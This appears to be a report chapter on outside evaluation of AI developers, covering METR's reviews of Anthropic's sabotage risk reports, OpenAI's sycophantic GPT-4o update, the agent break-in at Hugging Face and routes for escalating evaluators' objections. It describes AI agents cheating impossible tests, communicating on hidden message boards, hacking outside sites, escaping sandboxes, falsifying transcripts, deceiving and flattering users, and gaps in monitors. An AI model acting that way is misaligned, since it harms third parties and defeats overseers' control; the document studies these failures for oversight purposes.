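Anthropic tried the format before writing it into its policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning its successors' training data.

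METR read the complete report, some of the underlying test data and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research about the early Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out, and an innocent-looking chain of thought would then be weak evidence that the model was not being deceptive.

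Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. METR asked for details, which someone who had read only the finished report would not have known to do. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, so parts of the review still depended on what the company told it.

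METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some deception might be simple enough to do by something like instinct. A model could recognise a test, or avoid mentioning a bad goal, without writing anything down. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, but the possibility made Anthropic's test results less reassuring.

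An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it made edits in response to its reviewers. But METR did not publish the earlier draft, so outsiders know how many objections were removed but cannot read most of them.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

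METR solved that problem in its next review by publishing two versions. Anthropic shared its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after releasing the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, another draft critique by the internal team, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

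METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements about the evidence.

The first was about Anthropic's tests for hidden bad goals. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and objected that Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so they might have missed something worse. In one set of its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

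The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do alone. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

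METR found all five redactions reasonable but corrected some of the labels. Anthropic had marked one passage as intellectual property when it contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought the company could publish part of another passage with little downside.

METR marked several of its objections as resolved by private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic told METR the cause and METR withdrew the objection, but the explanation is not public.

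In a private reply, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

### One objection, from first draft to revision

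METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, and an updated edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revision. A reader can follow a single objection from start to finish by reading both editions.

The first main claim in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* was that the company's usual training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. The argument focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. Anthropic reasoned that the main foreseeable danger was a model that learned to cheat for rewards and then carried the habit into other situations.

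METR objected that bad goals could also come from other stages of training, such as pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It rated this a "significant" issue and only "mostly" agreed with the claim. One of the doubts METR listed in its summary was about Anthropic's assumption that it could ignore these other sources.

After the revision, METR dropped the objection and removed that doubt from its summary. It then rated the reasoning "sufficient" and agreed with the claim outright. An appendix to both editions reproduces the withdrawn objection in full.

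Readers can see what METR objected to, that Anthropic changed its text in response, and how much the change altered METR's view. METR does not quote the new wording, so readers have to compare Anthropic's two versions to find out whether the company added evidence or just claimed less. METR (2026) expected the public report to match the March revision in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised another review if any further change affected its opinion.

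The appendix also leaves out some smaller changes. METR first wrote that the differences between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "are significant enough" that good behaviour by the older model offered no strong assurance about the newer one. In the second edition, METR changed this to "are plausibly significant enough" and dropped its demand for experimental evidence on the point. The appendix mentions only that METR updated its text on a small number of issues.

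After the revision, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues, plus one it had already marked as resolved, but it kept both major disagreements. Anthropic could meet most of the withdrawn objections by explaining its reasoning or narrowing a claim, but the two major disagreements required new experiments, which it could hardly have run in six days. METR recommends that people read the original edition, which is sensible because it shows how well the company argued before it had help.

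### The review of the section on automated research

METR discussed the survey of 16 employees again in its third review. Anthropic had relied on the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

For this review, Anthropic gave METR an internal critique, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from its employee survey. The most reassuring answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would tick the same box as someone who put it near zero. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help to rule a danger level in or out, and introduced the crucial question as one about capabilities "that we don't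 expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low estimates. Its own experiments on programmers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Anthropic had set out to show that the model could not fully automate research. METR's broader objection was that this would not rule out the danger of AI speeding research up enormously while humans still chose its direction.

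The extra access also settled METR's worry from March that Anthropic had pressed the five employees to change their answers. METR read summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think it had, but learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that missing answer as a no. METR proposed replacement wording and withdrew the objection before Anthropic had made the correction, whereas in March it had read the revised text before changing its view.

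METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Because METR reserves the rating "critical" for faults that make it disagree with the conclusion, it gave that rating to none of its objections. It says it would probably have called some of them critical without the outside evidence, so the ratings alone don't show how poorly it thought Anthropic had argued.

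### The August 2026 report

METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the misalignment section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

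METR had much more material for its November review of the section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

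In Anthropic's defence, the public statement matched its central estimate, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling, which is also the pace at which the policy's threshold for automated research applies. This is the best example so far of why an outsider should read the fuller version.

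METR also published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic explained that it had redacted information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was studying. METR partly made up for the redactions by printing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

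Neither review covers chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers the section on these weapons the most serious part of the August report, because Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards there. METR did not review the equivalent sections in February either, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. Nobody appears to have published an outside review of the August section. SecureBio, which Anthropic now names as one of its evaluators, would be an obvious choice to review it.

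The LTBT had not asked for a review of the August report when it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) urged the LTBT to request one no later than the next report. No later request has become public, so METR's reviews seem to have been voluntary on Anthropic's part. Anthropic does not appear to have published another full risk report since August, and its policy gives it until mid-February 2027 to do so.

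### What these reviews leave uncovered

METR has mostly worked under weaker terms than section 3.6 promises:

| Subject of the review | Published | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Review before publication, meant to catch leaks | Anthropic made no changes |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
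| Automated research, February report | May 2026 | Could redact or veto | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Misalignment, August report | October 2026 | Could redact or veto | Anthropic made no redactions; METR made minor edits after its comments |
| Automated research, August report | November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | METR describes all the redactions important to its conclusions |

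A veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's promise that reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely. Anthropic could not have used a veto secretly on the two reviews METR published in spring 2026, because METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the reports, although knowing that a review exists does not tell readers what it found.

The compulsory process would offer better terms, but Anthropic largely decides when it applies. In August the company's private estimate was just short of a doubling, and METR later judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have much less discretion if reviews were compulsory whenever it couldn't confidently rule out having crossed the threshold.

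Another weakness is that the reviews came out after the models did. METR published its pilot review five months after Opus 4's public release, and its next review five weeks after Opus 4.6's. METR says it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without those weeks of public use, which had brought no major incidents. That evidence doesn't exist before a release, so a review could not have given the same assurance when Anthropic was deciding whether to launch. When METR finished reviewing the February report, it had to note that its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

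The developer also chooses the argument that the reviewer examines. Anthropic's sabotage reports list ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and METR's ratings follow that list. METR can still look for omissions, and it asked Anthropic to restore the pilot report's assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. But a reviewer who must assess eight listed dangers in a month has little time to look for others.

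Mowshowitz argues that the August list is too narrow because it covers only harm that a model intends. He thinks much of the damage when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face was incidental to what the models were trying to do. He adds that good answers about eight chosen dangers are weak evidence about any others. An evaluator can avoid this problem by starting from its own questions, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report* and its October study of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in the October study.

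## What incident accounts show about warnings before and after the event

A reviewer who objects to a risk report does so before anyone knows whether the objection is right. Incident accounts are published after something has gone wrong, and the warnings they describe usually become public only because they turned out to matter. Often the company that failed to act on the warning writes the account. In OpenAI's accounts of its GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in, its own staff, not external evaluators, noticed something early.

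### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains how the update came to be released.

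The "expert testers" OpenAI refers to were employees rather than outside specialists. They were experienced model designers who spend time with each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company considered holding the update back solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, but decided to launch it, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

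The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward during training. OpenAI believes this added reward helped to weaken the main reward that had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to please users therefore did well in the trial. The testers' judgment was a more independent check, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have supported it.

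On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials "overrule those vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). His reading is fair, although OpenAI does not say that any tester advised against the launch. A remark that something feels off is easy to overrule, partly because no one can tell from it what to fix.

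OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It did not promise to record testers' objections or to disclose when it launched a model despite them.

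OpenAI's account doesn't identify who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy, or whether any testers came from outside the company. There may have been no outside testers, because OpenAI used external red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. Outsiders know about the unease only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

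### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI staff also saw the first known signs of trouble before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let the company's hacking tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was. By 11 July, agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

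The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone gave a warning. OpenAI writes that the team "observed" the activity, but not whether the team told anyone, or whom. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs", which could mean that a manager weighed the team's concern and wrongly dismissed it, or that the concern never left the team and nobody weighed it.

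OpenAI does not mention a warning from an external evaluator. Evaluators probably had no chance to give one, because most outside testing takes place shortly before a release, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, arguing that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to start testing during training.

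### How a two-day investigation became six

After the event, METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. Their work shows that outsiders can object to the evidence and get more of it.

OpenAI had planned to host the investigators from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They began with about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how it had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when it told them it had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete. They returned on 15 and 16 August and received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. This set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

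The wider search greatly improved the evidence. Transcripts chosen for signs of an intrusion are a poor guide to how many agents visited the board without joining the attack. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also learned on the third visit that a recurring word in the messages was an agent's name, not a stage of a project as they had thought.

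Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

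One of the investigation's seven questions, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this conclusion. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

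GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did much of the investigators' analysis, had also powered some of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

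The investigation provides very little evidence about who had warned whom, because it did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This supports OpenAI's account of when the behaviour began, but not its account of who knew about it then.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a separate 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated "key findings". The company's summary of the incident doesn't specify which findings,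 so the public cannot tell whether anyone outside OpenAI verified its account of what staff saw in May.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. Such searches would help establish how early the warning signs appeared, but investigators would need internal messages and interviews to learn what employees did about them.

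### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The last of these matters most for accountability, because OpenAI resumed its tests in July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and its account doesn't name anyone who approved the restart.

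The company also set up automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With GPT-4o, by contrast, testers' unease could stop the launch only if it persuaded colleagues to hold it.

OpenAI also began monitoring more of its work. It had been monitoring many of its training runs, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimated that this monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

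In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps in July. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had announced a similar rule in August, so outsiders can't tell from this statement alone how much of the improvement was due to METR.

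The August measures did not prevent further problems. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month it paused training again because agents had escaped another secure test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the earlier upgrades as insufficient.

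In this case an external evaluator, Transluce, said it had found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) reported it for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Outsiders at least know of the claim and who made it, because Transluce went public.

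### The August pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI sometimes stopped work because of what it had found. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

The company's explanation varied with its audience. Its post cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. On the same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that misalignment may have been the main reason. All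 of these explanations can be true, but a later reader could not tell which reason was decisive.

OpenAI does not credit any external evaluator with prompting the pause. METR and Redwood Research were visiting its offices during those weeks, but its planned repairs were outside their scope. In the August post, OpenAI mentions outside organisations only to say that it intends to involve them as its approach develops.

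On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done badly in alignment testing. It deceived more readily than earlier models and was more likely to overstep its instructions in order to finish a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

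The warning about GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have come from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the concerns to internal testing. No external evaluator appears to have said publicly that it tested the model or advised against releasing it, though one may have done either under a confidentiality agreement.

In spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. By September 2026, deception was one of its reasons for cancelling a launch, the kind of decision it had promised after GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have had that promise in mind, but the cancellation is decent evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a release.

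OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's test results, the standard it missed or the names of the people who decided to cancel the release. This is partly because developers normally don't publish a system card when they cancel a release. Outsiders may therefore learn less about a model that failed its safety tests than about one that passed.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company seems to have made it alone. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, also welcomed it and asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made", in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. People who approve of the decision have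 as much reason to want the details as people who doubt it, because without knowing what standard OpenAI used, they can't tell whether it holds its next model to the same one.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also published a proposal for how to make such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would create a record even for models that are never released to the public, though outsiders would benefit only if OpenAI let them read it. The company calls full safety cases, meaning rigorous arguments about risk backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star".

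In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also gives the dates of the second training pause, 20 September to 1 October, and acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders can't tell from these details who weighed the evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra or whether anyone disagreed.

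### Hindsight and the warnings that leave no trace

A tester's remark that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off is remembered, and sounds prescient, only because the update went badly. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Judging whether testers' unease is a reliable signal would require knowing how they felt about the other updates too.

Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 of 100 updates, and two of those 20 go badly wrong while the other 98 updates are fine. The accounts of both incidents will mention the testers' unease, and readers may conclude that the company should always listen to them. But doing so would mean holding back 18 harmless updates to stop two bad ones. That could be well worth it if the danger is a model that breaks into other companies, and less so if the danger is an irritating tone. Because incident accounts leave out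 the 18 harmless updates, they aren't enough to judge whether a company should hold back every update that makes testers uneasy.

Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, OpenAI had improved the monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI would catch the same attack again, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

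Warnings that a developer heeds are even harder to find, because they often prevent the incident that would have led to an account. If an evaluator finds a fault and the developer delays a launch for a week to fix it, there is nothing to explain to the public. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. Another came in July 2026, when OpenAI described problems it had found with an unreleased model in use inside the company. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" for more testing. OpenAI decided how much to disclose in both cases, and both reflect fairly well on it.

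It is also hard to tell whether a warning was accurate if the developer heeded it. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare its test results with how it would have behaved in public use.

Warnings that a developer rejected without any harm following are the rarest cases in the record. The developer has little reason to mention them, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from doing so. No disaster followed Apollo's advice about the early version of Claude Opus 4, and the advice became public only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The lack of outside warnings in OpenAI's accounts is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

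## How an unresolved objection can be escalated

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI company finds that the system for monitoring the company's AI agents misses some of their actions, but the team that runs the system thinks the gap is harmless and declines to close it. The evaluator can drop the matter, publish the finding if the contract allows, or take it to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for such disputes: no formal route, or escalation to a named senior employee, an independent oversight body, or a government body. They want companies to name the senior employee and open a route to the oversight body now, and to add the government route as embedded assessments mature.

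### No formal route

METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 seems to have had no formal process for escalating an unresolved objection. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report does not describe any process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix what METR found. The two organisations may have agreed on one privately. In at least one case, METR didn't need to escalate. It found a bug that left subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

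The quick fix shows that Anthropic took the finding seriously. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a disputed finding, because nobody there seems to have argued against fixing the bug.

Without a formal route, nothing triggers escalation. The evaluator talks to whoever at the company will listen, and that person can do whatever their job allows. Companies may prefer this because it doesn't commit them to handling a finding in any particular way. But if the monitoring team refuses to act, the evaluator has nobody to appeal to and can't be sure that senior managers will hear of the problem.

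Outsiders without a contract are in much the same position. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security flaws, bug bounties (payments for finding faults), an email address for safety problems and informal contact with researchers. These channels help a report reach the company, but they don't give the sender a way to contest the company's answer.

### A named senior employee

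In this arrangement, the evaluator must send its findings to one senior person responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whether or not there is a disagreement. That person is formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response, so the monitoring team can't quietly settle the matter by itself.

Escalation fails if the recipient wants to play down the finding or can't make colleagues accept an expensive fix. At Anthropic, an evaluator who escalates an objection about a risk report to the Responsible Scaling Officer would also be appealing to one of the two people who approved the report, since the officer and the chief executive approve those reports together.

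Senior people may not act on an objection even when it reaches them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in leaves unclear whether anyone had warned its leaders. A New York Times article, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees had raised the alarm by email months before the company's models went rogue. According to the article, top executives ignored the warnings and told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI responds that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

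### An independent oversight body

An evaluator could take a serious or unresolved objection past management to the board, or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It is difficult to decide when an objection counts as unresolved, and Charnock and colleagues don't specify criteria. They also point out that after an assessment, an evaluator may not learn whether the company fixed anything until the next one.

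A deadline would solve part of this problem. For example, the objection would go to the board automatically if the company had neither closed the monitoring gap nor explained its refusal within 30 days.

The bodies that receive an escalated objection have different powers. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually have no vote on a risk report, though the LTBT can request an outside review of one.

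An oversight body can also fail because its members lack the expertise to judge a technical dispute. OpenAI's committee gained some of that expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An evaluator could expect him to consider a serious objection carefully, but only if it reaches the committee, and neither company appears to have published a procedure that lets evaluators write to its overseers directly.

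### A government body

Charnock and colleagues would reserve escalation to an outside agency for particularly serious cases that the company's own overseers have failed to resolve, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The contract would name the agency and define the threshold for contacting it. If a case met that threshold, the evaluator would write the agency a special report with few redactions. Depending on its powers, the agency might investigate or order the company to fix the problem.

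An agency may understand the objection but have little power to act on it, or have the power but not understand the objection. California's attorney general, for example, can enforce SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies.

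### Reporting channels for staff

Employees have clearer routes than evaluators do. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report, document its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that employees could also make informal inquiries about possible violations.

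Anthropic has also limited its use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company. It says that such a clause will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, or from revealing that the clause exists. According to The Information, OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. The main text of OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns doesn't mention such agreements.

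In other ways, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than Anthropic's. Staff can report any good-faith concern about the safety of OpenAI's technology, even if nobody has broken a rule. They can report anonymously through a hotline run by the compliance department, which can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can also go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first.

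Neither channel helps much when leadership has heard an objection and rejected it. Anthropic's channel is for breaches of its policy, and executives do not breach that policy by reading an evaluator's criticism of a risk report and disagreeing with it. At OpenAI, the compliance department checks whether "the right decision makers" are acting on sufficient information. If so, it can conclude that the decision was theirs to make. An employee could therefore use either channel to report that someone had hidden an evaluator's objection from the executives, but probably not to reopen a decision they made after reading it.

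Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable policy. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, which should include Google, to let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee monthly and summarise the reports for its officers and directors every quarter. It is less clear whether the law helps Google DeepMind's staff in London.

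A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, warns that internal policies usually create no legal rights, because American employment contracts tend to preserve the employer's freedom to dismiss people. It cites research finding that more than nine in ten of the retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Reporting internally therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though the finding doesn't prove that it is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since most people may report internally first.

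### Why evaluators depend on staff

Anthropic shows the unredacted version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, who can notice things that evaluators cannot. These employees can object if the public version leaves out too much, and their objection could lead Anthropic to declare the report "significantly redacted", which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

This is a useful check on the published report, but a weaker one on how Anthropic treats evaluators. The 200 employees see the final report, but not necessarily the comments that evaluators sent while Anthropic was writing it. An employee who had worked with the evaluator would be more likely to notice that a criticism was missing.

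Staff can also tell evaluators when a company's formal account doesn't match what happens in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and listed misleading an evaluator as one possible subject for whistleblowing.

Employees who talk to evaluators take a risk. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government authorities, and an organisation like METR isn't one. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Cautious employees will share very little if their company hasn't made clear what they may share.

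This became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were fired over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

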